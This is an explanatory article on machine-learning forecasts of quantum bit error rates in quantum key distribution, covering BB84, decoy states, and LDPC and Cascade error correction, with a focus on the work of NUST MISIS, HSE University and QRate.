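# Machine-learning forecasts of error rates in quantum key distribution: the work of NUST MISIS, HSE University and QRate

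## What did the researchers announce, and what is quantum key distribution?

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two parties form a shared secret key by sending quantum states of light, in which eavesdropping causes errors. In early February 2026, two Moscow universities, the National University of Science and Technology MISIS (NUST MISIS) and HSE University, and the Russian company QRate announced that they had trained machine-learning models to forecast the quantum bit error rate (QBER), the fraction of bits in a piece of the key on which the two parties' copies disagree. QKD equipment corrects these errors with an error-correcting code, which must be chosen before the number of errors is known. A good forecast makes it possible to choose a code that discloses little about the key.

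In NUST MISIS's announcement, *The Key to Security*, Andrey Tayduganov, who heads the university's laboratory of quantum communications theory, said that the algorithm analyses the system's telemetry in real time and selects a correction mode for each block of key. The models use past error rates, along with the error rates and detection probabilities of decoy pulses, which are laser pulses that carry no key bits and are used to measure the channel. A sudden change in the channel or in the receiver's detectors also shows up in the decoy figures, which helps the models correct their forecast for the pulses that carry key.

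In *A Machine-Learning Approach to Quantum State Estimation*, the journal paper behind the announcement, Nigmatullin, Borisov and colleagues (2025) report that lightweight models can outperform complex neural networks on this task. One example is gradient-boosted exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values corrected by small decision trees. The headline, which credited "a Neural Network", is therefore a poor description. Nigmatullin and colleagues link the forecast to the code rate, which fixes how much checking information the parties exchange for a block. Press coverage confused this purpose, with www1.ru's *New Algorithm for Improving the Reliability of Quantum Communication* saying that the forecast is used to choose the size of the blocks.

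Denis Derkach, who runs a big-data laboratory at HSE University, made the main claim for the work in the announcement. He said the method "has been validated on real experimental data", whereas researchers test most published approaches only in simulation. The team tested the method on both recorded data and a running link. *An approach to quantum channel state estimation based on machine learning models* (Nigmatullin, Borisov and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides from October, describes comparisons on test datasets and then experiments on real transmitters.

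### How BB84 makes a key

Two people who want to encrypt their messages first need a key that only they hold. Most internet traffic relies on public-key methods such as RSA, which are safe only as long as certain mathematical problems, such as factoring large numbers, stay hard. *Security of the decoy state method for quantum key distribution* (Trushechkin, Kiktenko and colleagues, 2021) points out that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve those problems efficiently. Quantum key distribution (QKD) relies on physics instead. It is secure against an eavesdropper with any amount of computing power, provided that the equipment behaves as the security proof assumes. *Quantum Key Distribution with Imperfections* (Andriolo, Vasquez and colleagues, 2026) reviews demonstrations in which researchers broke commercial systems because the hardware did not behave as assumed.

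The most common protocol, BB84, is named after Charles Bennett, Gilles Brassard and the year 1984. QRate's QKD-312 system runs it, as Kupriyanov, Kagramanyan and Rudavin show in *Polarization drift compensation using supervised and reinforcement learning*. In the original paper, *Quantum cryptography*, Bennett and Brassard explain that a photon with polarization angle α passes through a filter at angle β with probability cos²(α − β). It always passes if the angles agree, never if they differ by 90°, and half the time if they differ by 45°. A photon that passes takes on the filter's angle and keeps no trace of its earlier one. Quantum mechanics also rules out copying an unknown state, so nobody can copy the photon first and measure the copies.

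The sender, by convention called Alice, randomly chooses a bit and, independently, one of two settings, called bases. In the rectilinear setting, a horizontal photon stands for 0 and a vertical one for 1. In the diagonal setting, 45° stands for 0 and 135° for 1. She sends the photon to the receiver, Bob. He does not know which setting she used, so he picks one at random, measures the photon and records the result. After many pulses, Bob tells Alice over an ordinary public channel which pulses he detected and which setting he used for each, and she tells him where the settings agreed. Neither mentions a bit value. They discard every pulse for which the settings differed, and the remaining bits form the sifted key.

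The eight pulses below use the bits and settings from a worked example in *Design and Experimental Realization of Various Protocols for Secure Quantum Computation* (2025). R stands for rectilinear and D for diagonal. The last two rows show what Bob would read on a perfect link and what the two parties keep.

| Pulse | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
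| Alice's setting | R | R | D | R | D | R | D | D |
| Bob's setting | R | R | R | D | D | D | R | D |
| Bob's reading | 0 | 1 | random | random | 0 | random | random | 1 |
| Sifted key | 0 | 1 | – | – | 0 | – | – | 1 |

The settings agree for pulses 1, 2, 5 and 8, so both parties keep 0101. That is half the detected pulses, which is the average when both settings are equally likely. Trushechkin and colleagues describe a later variant that discards fewer pulses. Both parties use one setting most of the time and take the key only from it, and they use the rarer setting to check for eavesdropping.

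An eavesdropper who intercepts the photons must measure them before she learns Alice's settings. Suppose she measures every photon in the rectilinear setting and sends Bob a replacement. This is the wrong setting for half of the photons. When Bob measures those replacements in Alice's original setting, he gets random answers, half of which are wrong. Her interference therefore puts errors into a quarter of the sifted key. Bennett and Brassard also state that, for any measurement of this kind, an eavesdropper who gains b bits of expected information about a key bit, where b is at most 1/2, causes an error in that bit with probability at least b/2.

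### Errors without an eavesdropper, and the 11% limit

An error rate of 25% would be hard to miss. The difficulty is that real links make errors with nobody listening. If the fibre had turned the polarization of pulse 8 and Bob had read 0 instead of 1, the two sifted keys would be 0101 and 0100, with a QBER of one in four. (Real systems count over thousands of bits, and a healthy link has a far lower rate.)

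Polarization drift in the fibre is a persistent cause of errors. Kupriyanov and colleagues worked on a controller at the receiving end of the QRate system that must continuously correct the polarization in real time. Misaligned optics have the same effect, because Bob's rectilinear basis then differs slightly from Alice's. The detectors add errors through dark counts, which are clicks registered without a photon. A dark count gives a random bit, which is wrong half the time.

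Dark counts matter more as the link gets longer, because fewer real photons arrive to outnumber them. Trushechkin and colleagues give the error rate they cause among single-photon pulses as p/(2Y), where p is the probability of a dark count and Y the probability that a single-photon pulse produces any click. Their example has a dark-count probability of one in a million, detectors that register 10% of photons, and fibre that loses 0.2 decibels per kilometre. With those values, dark counts cause an error rate of 0.05% at 100 kilometres and about 4.5% at 200. By these figures, dark counts can be the main source of errors only on long links, although Trushechkin and colleagues consider them the main source at realistic distances. On a 100-kilometre link with the same detectors and an error rate of a few percent, nearly all the errors would come from something else, probably misalignment. This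 matters for forecasting because misalignment can build up and then vanish when the system recalibrates.

Alice and Bob cannot tell a wrong bit caused by the fibre from one caused by an eavesdropper. Security proofs therefore take the pessimistic view, as Andriolo and colleagues explain, and attribute the disturbance to her. Every error then costs key twice over. The parties have to disclose information in public to correct the errors, and they have to shorten the key to remove whatever the eavesdropper may have learned while causing them. In the simplest case each of these costs a fraction h(e) of the sifted key, where e is the QBER and

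h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

is the binary entropy, a measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. What remains is 1 − 2h(e). At a QBER of 3% that leaves about 61% of the sifted key, at 5% about 43%, and at 11% practically nothing. The 11% limit comes from Shor and Preskill, in *Simple Proof of Security of the BB84 Quantum Key Distribution Protocol*, who proved BB84 secure as long as the error rates stay below that point.

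The number applies to an ideal case with true single photons, the same error rate in both settings, a very long key and perfectly efficient error correction. Trushechkin and colleagues note that the tolerable rate is lower in practice, because some pulses contain several photons and finite samples are subject to statistical fluctuations. Inefficient error correction lowers it further. They cite codes that disclose 1.22 times the theoretical minimum amount of information. Multiplying the correction term by that factor makes the remaining fraction 1 − 2.22h(e), which reaches zero at an error rate of about 9.4%.

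### Weak laser pulses and decoys

Shor and Preskill's proof did not cover the light source that most systems use. Producing single photons on demand at a high rate is difficult, so equipment makers weaken the pulses of an ordinary laser until they contain less than one photon on average. The number of photons in a pulse follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 0.5, about 61% of pulses are empty, 30% contain one photon and 9% contain two or more, so nearly a quarter of the non-empty pulses carry extra copies of the bit.

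Because of those copies, eavesdropping doesn't always cause errors. An eavesdropper could in principle count the photons in each pulse without disturbing their polarization, keep one photon from every pulse that has several, and measure it after Alice has announced her settings. She could also block single-photon pulses, which would look like ordinary loss in the fibre. On a link with enough loss, she would learn the whole key without causing any errors. Nobody had carried out this kind of photon counting when Trushechkin and colleagues wrote in 2021, but a security proof has to allow for it.

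One remedy is to make the pulses even weaker. *Optimizing Decoy State Enabled Quantum Key Distribution Systems to Maximize Quantum Throughput* (2016) gives 0.1 photons per pulse as the typical average for systems without decoys. Weaker pulses slow key generation, however. According to *Detector decoy quantum key distribution* (2008), the achievable key rate falls with the square of the channel's transmission, whereas with a true single-photon source it falls only in proportion to the transmission. On a link that lets through one photon in a hundred, this reduces the key rate by a factor of roughly 10,000, compared with roughly 100 for a single-photon source.

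Decoy pulses recover the better scaling. Alice switches at random between a signal intensity, whose pulses carry the key, and one or more lower decoy intensities. She reveals which pulses were decoys only after Bob has finished measuring. The eavesdropper can count the photons in a pulse but can't tell whether a single photon came from a signal or a decoy, so she has to treat both alike. In the example that Trushechkin and colleagues use, signal pulses average 0.5 photons and decoys 0.01 or 0.001, so almost every non-empty decoy holds a single photon. If the eavesdropper blocked single photons, Bob would detect almost none of the decoys, and he and Alice would notice.

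The method also yields numbers. For each intensity μ the parties measure the gain Q, the probability that a pulse of that intensity produces a detection:

Q = Σ e^(−μ) · (μ^i / i!) · Y_i, summed over photon numbers i = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Y_i is the probability that a pulse with i photons produces a click. It depends on the fibre, the detectors and anything the eavesdropper does, but not on the intensity that Alice chose. Several intensities therefore give several equations in the same unknowns, and from these the parties can work out a lower bound on Y₁, the figure for single photons. The error rates of the decoys similarly give an upper bound on the single-photon error rate e₁. The fraction of sifted key that survives then becomes

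R = (Q₁/Q) · [1 − h(e₁)] − h(E),

where Q₁/Q is the share of signal detections that came from single photons and E is the QBER of the signal pulses. A few decoy levels suffice. One weak decoy plus an empty pulse achieves nearly the key rate of infinitely many decoy intensities, according to *Satellite-Based Quantum Communication* (2026). A decoy-state system thus collects gains and error rates at several intensities as a matter of routine, and the Moscow models draw on these figures at no extra cost in hardware.

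### From detections to a finished key

Once the photons have arrived, everything else is ordinary computing and public messages. Kiktenko, Trushechkin and colleagues (2016), in *Post-processing procedure for industrial quantum key distribution systems*, describe the sequence for a fibre system developed in Russia:

1. Sifting removes the pulses that Bob did not detect, those with different settings, and the decoys.
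2. Error correction makes the two sifted keys identical. One party sends a list of parity checks, called a syndrome, and the other uses it to find the wrong bits and flip them.
3. Verification catches the rare cases in which correction has settled on a wrong answer. The parties compare short tags computed from their keys. In the 2016 system a 50-bit tag covered a batch of 256 blocks and left a chance of less than two in a trillion that differing keys would pass.
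4. Parameter estimation establishes the actual QBER, which the parties get by counting the bits that correction changed, and uses the decoy statistics to bound what an eavesdropper may know. If the error rate is too high, they make no key.
5. Privacy amplification shortens the key with a randomly chosen hash function, until the eavesdropper's possible knowledge of it becomes negligible. The cut also has to cover what the parties disclosed during correction.
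6. Authentication protects the public messages against forgery. It comes last in the list but applies throughout. Alice and Bob need a short secret in common before their first session and afterwards set aside part of each new key for the purpose, up to 15% in the 2016 system.

Many descriptions of QKD put parameter estimation before error correction. In Bennett and Brassard's protocol, Alice and Bob reveal a random sample of the sifted key, perhaps a third of it, and then discard that sample. Counting the corrected bits instead avoids discarding a sample and gives the exact number of errors in each verified block, but the count is available only after error correction.

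The equipment must choose an error-correcting code for a piece of key before it knows how many errors the piece contains, and the forecasts are meant to help with that choice. A code meant for few errors may fail on a noisy piece, while one meant for many reveals more information than necessary. Kiktenko and colleagues used the error rate measured in one round to set up correction in the next, which is reasonable as long as the link stays steady, but real links do not always do so. Nigmatullin and colleagues mention drifting calibration and outliers. The MIEM HSE project page for the work lists two goals: to predict the error rate of the current frame as precisely as possible before correction, and to spot abrupt jumps in time to adapt the code.

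## How are errors in the key corrected, and why must the error rate be estimated first?

Bob can compare parities with Alice to find the errors in his sifted key without seeing her bits. The parity of a group of bits is 0 if the group contains an even number of ones and 1 if the number is odd. If Alice and Bob get different parities for the same group, an odd number of Bob's bits in that group are wrong. A single mismatch shows only that the group contains an error, but comparing the parities of several overlapping groups can show where it is.

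### Syndromes: a seven-bit example

The Hamming code, one of the simplest error-correcting codes, uses three parity checks to locate a single error among seven bits. The bits are numbered in binary from 001 to 111. The first check covers the bits whose numbers have a 1 in the left place, the second covers those with a 1 in the middle place, and the third covers those with a 1 in the right place. The three parities, written in that order, form the syndrome.

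Suppose that Alice holds 1011001 and that Bob's copy, 1011101, differs from hers in bit 5.

| Check | Positions | Alice's bits | Alice's parity | Bob's bits | Bob's parity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Alice sends her syndrome, 001. Bob works out his own, 100, and adds the two without carrying, so that 1 + 1 gives 0. The sum is 101, which is binary for 5, so he flips bit 5 and now has Alice's string.

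This works because the key itself drops out of the sum. Scarinzi, Orsucci and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of Information Reconciliation for Decoy-State Quantum Key Distribution*, write H for the table of checks and z_A and z_B for the two keys. Then

s_A + s_B = H · (z_A + z_B) = H · e,

where e is the error pattern, a string with a 1 wherever the keys differ. The sum of the two syndromes is the syndrome of the errors alone.

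This correction discloses three bits. An eavesdropper who reads the syndrome can narrow Alice's string from 128 possibilities to 16, so at most four bits' worth of it remains secret. According to Scarinzi and colleagues, the parties must remove one bit from the corrected key for every bit of information sent over the public channel.

The seven-bit code cannot correct two errors in the same block. If bits 5 and 6 were both wrong, the sum would be 101 + 110 = 011, and Bob would flip bit 3, leaving three errors. At a QBER of 2%, a little under 1% of seven-bit blocks contain two or more errors. The code also discloses three bits out of seven, or 43% of the key, which is about three times the theoretical minimum at this error rate.

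### The least that Alice must disclose

To correct his key, Bob has to determine which of the plausible error patterns occurred. At a QBER of 2%, a sub-block of 27,200 bits, the size in the Moscow system, contains about 544 errors, and there are roughly 2^3847 ways to place them. Identifying the right one takes about 3,847 bits of information. For n bits at an error rate E, the minimum is n · h₂(E), where h₂ is the binary entropy, written as h in the earlier key-rate formulas. At 2%, h₂ is 0.1414. This minimum applies to very long keys with independent errors.

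Real codes disclose more bits than the minimum. The correction efficiency, f_EC, is the number of bits disclosed divided by that minimum, so 1 is ideal and larger values are worse. The last column below uses 1.15. In *Asymmetric Adaptive LDPC-Based Information Reconciliation for Industrial Quantum Key Distribution*, Borisov, Petrov and Tayduganov (2022) found that this starting value worked best in the system used for the Moscow forecasts.

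| QBER | h₂ | Minimum for 27,200 bits | At f_EC = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0808 | 2,198 | 2,527 |
| 2% | 0.1414 | 3,847 | 4,424 |
| 3% | 0.1944 | 5,287 | 6,081 |
| 5% | 0.2864 | 7,790 | 8,958 |
| 8% | 0.4022 | 10,939 | 12,580 |

The number of bits Alice must disclose rises steeply at low error rates. An increase in the error rate from 1% to 2% adds about 1,900 bits, or 7% of the sub-block.

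### How LDPC codes correct thousands of bits

A low-density parity-check (LDPC) code applies the syndrome method to a long string all at once. "Low density" means that each check covers only a few bits and each bit belongs to only a few checks. Alice's part stays easy, since she only adds up bits. Bob's part is much harder than with the Hamming code, because hundreds of errors overlap in the checks and he can't try every pattern. He uses an iterative method, belief propagation. Kiktenko, Trushechkin and colleagues (2016), in *Symmetric blind information reconciliation for quantum key distribution*, and Gao, Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Multi-Matrix Post-Processing for Quantum Key Distribution*, describe essentially the same steps:

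1. The decoder gives every key bit a starting confidence based on the estimated QBER. At an estimate of 2%, the odds that a bit is right are 49 to 1. At 6% they are about 16 to 1.
2. For each check, it works out what each bit should be, given the parity that Alice sent and the current values of the other bits in the check. The result counts for a lot if all the other bits are reliable, and for little if even one of them is doubtful.
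3. For each bit, it adds the results from all of that bit's checks to the starting confidence. If the checks outweigh the starting confidence, the bit flips.
4. It tests whether the new string satisfies every check. If not, it goes back to step 2.

Decoding can fail in two ways. The string may never satisfy all the checks, in which case the decoder eventually stops. Gao and colleagues stop it after 100 iterations, while Kiktenko and colleagues stop it when the average confidence no longer grows. Less often, the decoder produces a string that satisfies every check but is still wrong, and the verification step has to catch it.

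The estimated QBER determines how many checks Alice sends and sets the starting confidence in step 1. On satellite links, the error rate changes as the satellite passes overhead, so Scarinzi and colleagues gave the decoder a separate starting confidence for each bit, based on conditions when the bit arrived. In simulations, this made the final key almost 3% longer.

Long strings are easier to correct efficiently because the number of errors varies less relative to its average. In 27,200 bits at a true error probability of 2%, the number of errors typically varies by about 23 around the average of 544, or 4%. In a 1,944-bit string, a length that earlier Russian systems used, it varies by about 6 around 39, or 16%. No estimate of the underlying error rate can remove this variation, so the code needs some margin. However, longer strings take longer to decode. Borisov and colleagues accumulate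 key in blocks of 1.36 million bits and correct each block in 50 sub-blocks. Before decoding, Alice and Bob shuffle each sub-block in the same way to spread out bursts of errors.

### Cascade, the interactive alternative

Cascade is an older method in which Alice and Bob find errors by exchanging messages. They divide the key into short blocks and compare one parity for each. The original rule sets the block length at 0.73 divided by the estimated QBER, which is 36 bits at 2%. If a block's parities differ, Alice and Bob halve the block, compare the parity of one half, and continue with whichever half contains the mismatch. Finding one wrong bit in a 36-bit block takes at most six steps.

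This search misses blocks with an even number of errors, so Alice and Bob shuffle the key, double the block length and search again. Each error they find in a later pass also belonged to a block in an earlier pass. That block's parities matched because it contained an even number of errors, so once Bob corrects one, an odd number remains. The parties can then go back and search that block, which may expose errors in other blocks, and the method is named after this chain of corrections.

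Mueller, De Lazzari and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Performance of Cascade and LDPC-codes for Information Reconciliation*, using an industrial system from Quantum Telecommunications Italy. They ran it for about 27 hours with the temperature control switched off, so that the error rate would change, and corrected the key in frames of 65,536 bits. Cascade achieved an average f_EC of 1.036 and the LDPC codes 1.166. At a QBER of 2%, a difference of that size comes to 500 bits per 27,200-bit sub-block. But Cascade needed an average of 446 messages per frame, compared with about three for the LDPC codes.

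Other comparisons only partly agree. In *A Tutorial on Practical QKD Post-Processing Algorithms Using a GUI-Based Simulation Framework*, Nath, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also found that Cascade disclosed the least at error rates below 11%. Their LDPC codes did much worse than Mueller's, disclosing about 48% of the key at a QBER of 6%, where the minimum is 33%. They used segments of at most 4,224 bits, and Mueller and colleagues advise against short codes because they are inefficient. Kiktenko and colleagues, however, rated LDPC codes as typically more efficient than Cascade above a QBER of 2%. The comparison depends heavily on the version of Cascade. Mueller's team used a modified one that can reach an efficiency of 1.025, the best value that Andriolo and colleagues report for the method.

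Cascade discloses less information about the key than LDPC codes do, but it is delayed while messages travel back and forth. In Mueller's simulations, raising the one-way delay from 1 to 5 milliseconds cut Cascade's throughput by around 60%. Borisov and colleagues had another reason to prefer LDPC codes, which let Alice leave all the decoding to Bob. They wanted a small, cheap transmitter, for example in a city network where one powerful receiver serves many users.

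### Fine-tuning a code: puncturing and shortening

An LDPC code has a fixed table of checks, so its code rate R, which is one minus the ratio of syndrome length to frame length, is also fixed. The Moscow system has nine codes, with rates from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05. Without adjustment, a code of rate 0.8 discloses 20% of the key whatever the error rate. That gives an f_EC of 1.41 at a QBER of 2%, which is wasteful, and 1.03 at 3%, which leaves the decoder almost no margin. An earlier Russian system used a single code of rate 3/4 at a QBER of about 1.9%, for an f_EC of 1.84. Kiktenko and colleagues calculated that an adaptive method could lower this to about 1.3 and yield 10% more key.

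To get values between the steps, Alice and Bob add extra bits to each sub-block before computing the syndrome. In the system that Borisov and colleagues describe, 27,200 key bits and 4,800 extra bits make up a frame of 32,000. The extra bits come in two kinds:

- **Shortened bits** have values that both parties know, and so does the eavesdropper. They can't contain errors, so the same number of checks has fewer uncertain bits to deal with. Shortening lowers the effective code rate and makes decoding easier.
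- **Punctured bits** have random values that each party generates separately. Bob knows nothing about Alice's values, so these bits make decoding harder. They also hide part of the syndrome. If a check includes one of Alice's punctured bits, its parity is random to anyone who doesn't know that bit. Puncturing raises the effective code rate and reduces disclosure.

With p punctured bits, a syndrome of m bits discloses only m − p bits about the key, provided the punctured bits are suitably placed. Their placement also affects how well decoding works. Kiktenko and colleagues place them so that no check contains more than one, because the decoder initially gets no information from a check with two.

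The rate-0.8 code has a 6,400-bit syndrome. At an estimated QBER of 2%, the target from the table above is 4,424 disclosed bits, so the parties use 1,976 punctured and 2,824 shortened bits. At 3%, the target is 6,081, and they can keep the same code with 319 punctured and 4,481 shortened bits. When several codes could meet the target, the system uses the one with the highest rate, provided that the estimate is below that code's error threshold. The satellite system in *Key Reconciliation with RC-LDPC/Error Estimation for Satellite-based FSO/QKD Systems* (2026) also selects its code rate by comparing the estimated QBER with thresholds, which its designers set so that decoding fails for fewer than one frame in a thousand.

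The extra bits change how one has to count disclosure. Borisov and colleagues define

f_EC = (m − p + d) / [(N − p − s) · h₂(E)],

where N is the frame length, s the number of shortened bits and d the number of bits that Alice reveals later if the first attempt at decoding fails. The numerator is everything disclosed about the key, and N − p − s is the length of the sub-block.

### From efficiency to key length

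For the secret key that remains from a block, Borisov and colleagues give the formula

ℓ_sec ≈ ℓ_block · (1 − FER) · {κ₁ · [1 − h₂(E₁)] − f_EC · h₂(E)}.

The expression in braces is the decoy-state formula from earlier, except that f_EC now multiplies the last term, the share of the key disclosed during error correction. κ₁ is the lower bound on the single-photon share of the key, E₁ is the upper bound on the error rate of those bits, and E is the QBER of the signal pulses. ℓ_block is the length of the sifted key block, here 1.36 million bits. FER is the frame error rate, the share of frames (sub-blocks) whose decoding fails. The parties discard these frames, so 1 − FER is the share they keep.

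The prior estimate affects f_EC and the frame error rate, while the other quantities depend on the link. For example, if κ₁ is 0.6, E₁ is 3%, E is 2%, f_EC is 1.15 and no frames fail, the expression in braces is 0.483 − 0.163 = 0.321, and the block yields about 436,000 secret bits. If f_EC rises to 1.25, the yield falls by 4.4%. If instead 1% of the frames fail, it falls by 1%.

Disclosing fewer bits makes failures more likely. f_EC also matters more at higher error rates. Mueller and colleagues calculate that raising it from 1.0 to 1.4 uses up another 3% of the sifted key at a QBER of 1%, but another 16% at a QBER of 8%.

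The formula doesn't account for time. To get the secret key rate, Borisov and colleagues divide the key length by the time it takes to generate and process the block. A code that succeeds after many attempts can therefore still slow the system down.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Too high an estimate wastes key, and too low a one can make decoding fail. An underestimate can also mean that Bob spends longer decoding or even ends up with a wrong key, as Gao and colleagues point out. With the figures for a 27,200-bit sub-block, the cases look like this:

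| True QBER | Prior estimate | Bits disclosed at first | Minimum needed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4,424 | 3,847 | f_EC of 1.15 if decoding succeeds |
| 2% | 3% | 6,081 | 3,847 | f_EC of 1.58 |
| 3% | 2% | 4,424 | 5,287 | At least 863 bits short |

With the overestimate, Alice discloses 1,656 more bits than she would with the correct estimate. In the illustrative example above, this shortens the secret key by about a fifth. The loss is permanent because she can't take back what she has sent.

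The Moscow system can recover from an underestimated error rate by running extra rounds. When decoding fails, Alice reveals the values of some punctured bits, and Bob tries again with those bits known. If the punctured bits run out, she reveals key bits. A formula sets how many bits she reveals in each round, raising the target for f_EC by 0.03 each time. At an estimate of 2%, it gives about 19 bits in the first extra round and 35 in the second. At that pace, it would take twelve extra rounds to make up the 863 missing bits in the table. The system allows only a few milliseconds per frame, and if the time runs out, both parties discard the sub-block.

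Mueller and colleagues fixed the true QBER at 2%, 4% or 6% and gave both methods wrong estimates of it. Cascade's f_EC stayed below 1.2 when the estimate was off by up to four percentage points, while with LDPC codes it could rise to about 3 over a similar range. An accurate forecast therefore matters much more for a system with LDPC codes, such as the Moscow one, than for a system with Cascade. With Cascade, a wrong estimate mainly affects the number of messages. At a true QBER of 2%, overestimating by half a percentage point increased that number by more than 50%.

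In these tests, overestimating the error rate was usually better than underestimating it, but this may not hold for the Moscow system. Mueller's LDPC protocol always starts with as many punctured bits as possible, so an overestimate does no harm unless it leads to a different code. The Moscow system sets the number of punctured bits from the estimate, so even a small overestimate increases disclosure.

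### Could the equipment do without an estimate?

Mueller's protocol is a form of blind reconciliation, which was designed to work without an accurate estimate of the error rate. Alice first discloses very little information, then reveals more until Bob can correct the errors. Scarinzi and colleagues use a related scheme that starts with a high code rate and lowers it step by step, which they report almost always needs fewer than three attempts. There would be little point in forecasting the QBER if such methods worked well enough everywhere.

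One problem with blind schemes is the number of rounds they can take. Borisov and colleagues ran one on their own frames, using the code of rate 0.8 for error rates up to 3%. With all 4,800 extra bits punctured, the first message discloses only 1,600 bits. At a QBER of 2%, correction requires at least 3,847 bits, so the first decoding attempt is almost certain to fail. Alice reveals 480 more bits per round in this scheme, so at least five extra rounds are needed, each with another decoding attempt. Blind schemes also still need a rough estimate of the error rate to choose among their codes.

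Borisov's team compared their method with this scheme and with a second blind one, in which the number of revealed bits grows from round to round. They used data from QRate devices, with channel losses of up to 20 decibels and 45,000 frames for each setting. Their method produced about 20% more secret key than the scheme with fixed steps and about 40% more than the one with growing steps. It failed on fewer than one frame in a thousand, whereas the blind schemes failed on up to 10% of frames at 20 decibels.

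These gains don't come from the estimate alone. The new method reveals bits in smaller steps and can reveal key bits once the punctured ones run out, which the two blind schemes could not do. The team also had to adapt the blind schemes to its own codes and frame length. The comparison shows that the new method as a whole works better on this equipment, but not how much of the improvement comes from a good estimate.

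Borisov's team found that codes with rates of 0.75 and above are the most sensitive to a mismatch between the estimated and actual QBER, and concluded that low error rates need a more precise estimate. The QRate links in their tests had average error rates between about 1.2% and 2.4%, a range in which the system uses these codes.

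## How was the error rate estimated before machine learning?

QKD equipment can get a prior estimate of the QBER in several ways, each of which uses up key bits, requires extra messages or reduces accuracy. The least demanding is to assume a value typical of the equipment. Kiktenko, Malyshev and colleagues consider this suitable only for very stable channels (*Error estimation at the information reconciliation stage of quantum key distribution*, 2018). On other links, the parties have to measure the error rate of each piece of key or predict it from earlier pieces.

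### Comparing a sample of key bits

The parties can measure the error rate directly by comparing and then discarding a random sample of the key, as in Bennett and Brassard's original protocol. The accuracy depends on how many errors happen to fall in the sample. At a true QBER of 2%, a 10% sample of a 27,200-bit sub-block contains 54 errors on average, give or take 7, so the estimate is typically off by about 0.27 percentage points. To get within 0.1 points, the parties would have to publish about 19,600 bits, or 72% of the sub-block. Wang, Hai and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Error Estimation Method in Quantum Key Distribution*, estimate that a 10% sample shortens the final key by 10%.

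Short keys need proportionally larger samples. Morozov, Evsutin and Yarygin (2025), in *Sampling Rate Optimization for LDPC-Based Information Reconciliation Protocol in QKD*, looked for the smallest sample sufficient for a code from the 5G standard. With error rates below 20%, they needed at most 18% of a 264-bit key, but only 7% of a 1,056-bit key. The sample from the longer key is about 74 bits, which at a QBER of 2% contains one or two errors. A sample of that size can hardly distinguish a QBER of 1% from one of 3%, a difference that matters a great deal to the Moscow system.

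### Inferring the rate from syndromes

The syndromes also contain information about the number of errors, since more errors mean more mismatched checks. If each check covers d bits and the QBER is q, a check is mismatched with probability

p = ½ · [1 − (1 − 2q)^d].

Bob can count the mismatched checks and solve for the error rate, q. If each check covers 20 bits, about 28% are mismatched at a QBER of 2%, 35% at 3% and 48% at 8%. The mismatched share can't rise much above 50%, so the method becomes less sensitive as the error rate grows.

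This formula assumes that all checks cover the same number of bits and that the frame contains no punctured or shortened bits. Kiktenko and colleagues adapted the method to the codes that QKD systems use. They ignore every check that includes a punctured bit and leave shortened bits out of the count. Then they look for the QBER that makes the observed mismatches most likely, with a penalty for values outside the range from 1% to 8%. On their equipment, 1% was the lowest achievable error rate and 8% was the highest at which a secret key was possible.

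They tested the method on sifted keys from an industrial QKD system. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error, in percentage points, of three estimates: the error rate of the previous block, the syndrome estimate, and the plain average of the two.

| Key bits per block | Previous block | Syndrome | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 9,500 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
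| 19,000 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 38,000 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The syndrome estimate kept improving as blocks got longer, but the error of the previous-block estimate levelled off at around 0.26 points. Longer blocks have less chance variation, so the remaining error probably comes from real changes in the link between one block and the next. Averaging the two estimates worked best at every length because their errors are unrelated. It also halved the bias of the syndrome method, which overestimated the QBER by 0.2 points on the shortest blocks and by about 0.08 on the longest.

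However, Alice and Bob need a code before they can compute a syndrome. Kiktenko's team chose that code using the previous block's error rate, so their method refines an earlier estimate but can't replace it. Treeviriyanupab and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Integration of Rate-Adaptive Reconciliation with Syndrome-Based Error Estimation and Subblock Confirmation*, avoid relying on an earlier estimate by always starting with the highest-rate code. Alice sends its short syndrome, Bob estimates the QBER and reports it to her, and they then choose a code rate for the correction. The first syndrome counts towards the information that correction has to disclose anyway, so the estimate uses up no extra key, though it requires an additional exchange of messages.

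In their simulations, a 64,800-bit syndrome estimate was more accurate than a 5% or 10% sample at every error rate tested. A 16,200-bit estimate was less accurate than the 10% sample at error rates between 7% and 11%, where one would expect mismatched checks to provide less information.

### Blind correction

Martinez-Mateo, Elkouss and Martin (2012), in *Blind Reconciliation*, proposed starting without an estimate. One of their codes has a rate of 0.5 and a length of 2,000 bits, with 1,800 key bits and 200 extra bits. Alice punctures all 200 at first, so her 1,000-bit syndrome discloses only 800 bits about the key. In the version with three attempts, she reveals 100 of the punctured bits if Bob can't decode, and the other 100 if he fails again, which raises the total disclosed to 900 and then 1,000 bits. Alice and Bob don't have to sample any of the key, but each failure requires another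 message and another decoding attempt.

Smaller steps waste less because Alice stops closer to the amount Bob needs. Revealing one bit at a time gave the best efficiency, but it could take 200 rounds. Martinez-Mateo's team found that three attempts came fairly close to that efficiency.

However, Alice can't disclose less than the first message contains. In this example that is 44% of the key, which is the theoretical minimum for a QBER of about 9% but more than three times the minimum for a QBER of 2%. The parties therefore still need a rough idea of the error rate to choose a suitable code, and Martinez-Mateo and colleagues found that efficiency got worse at low error rates.

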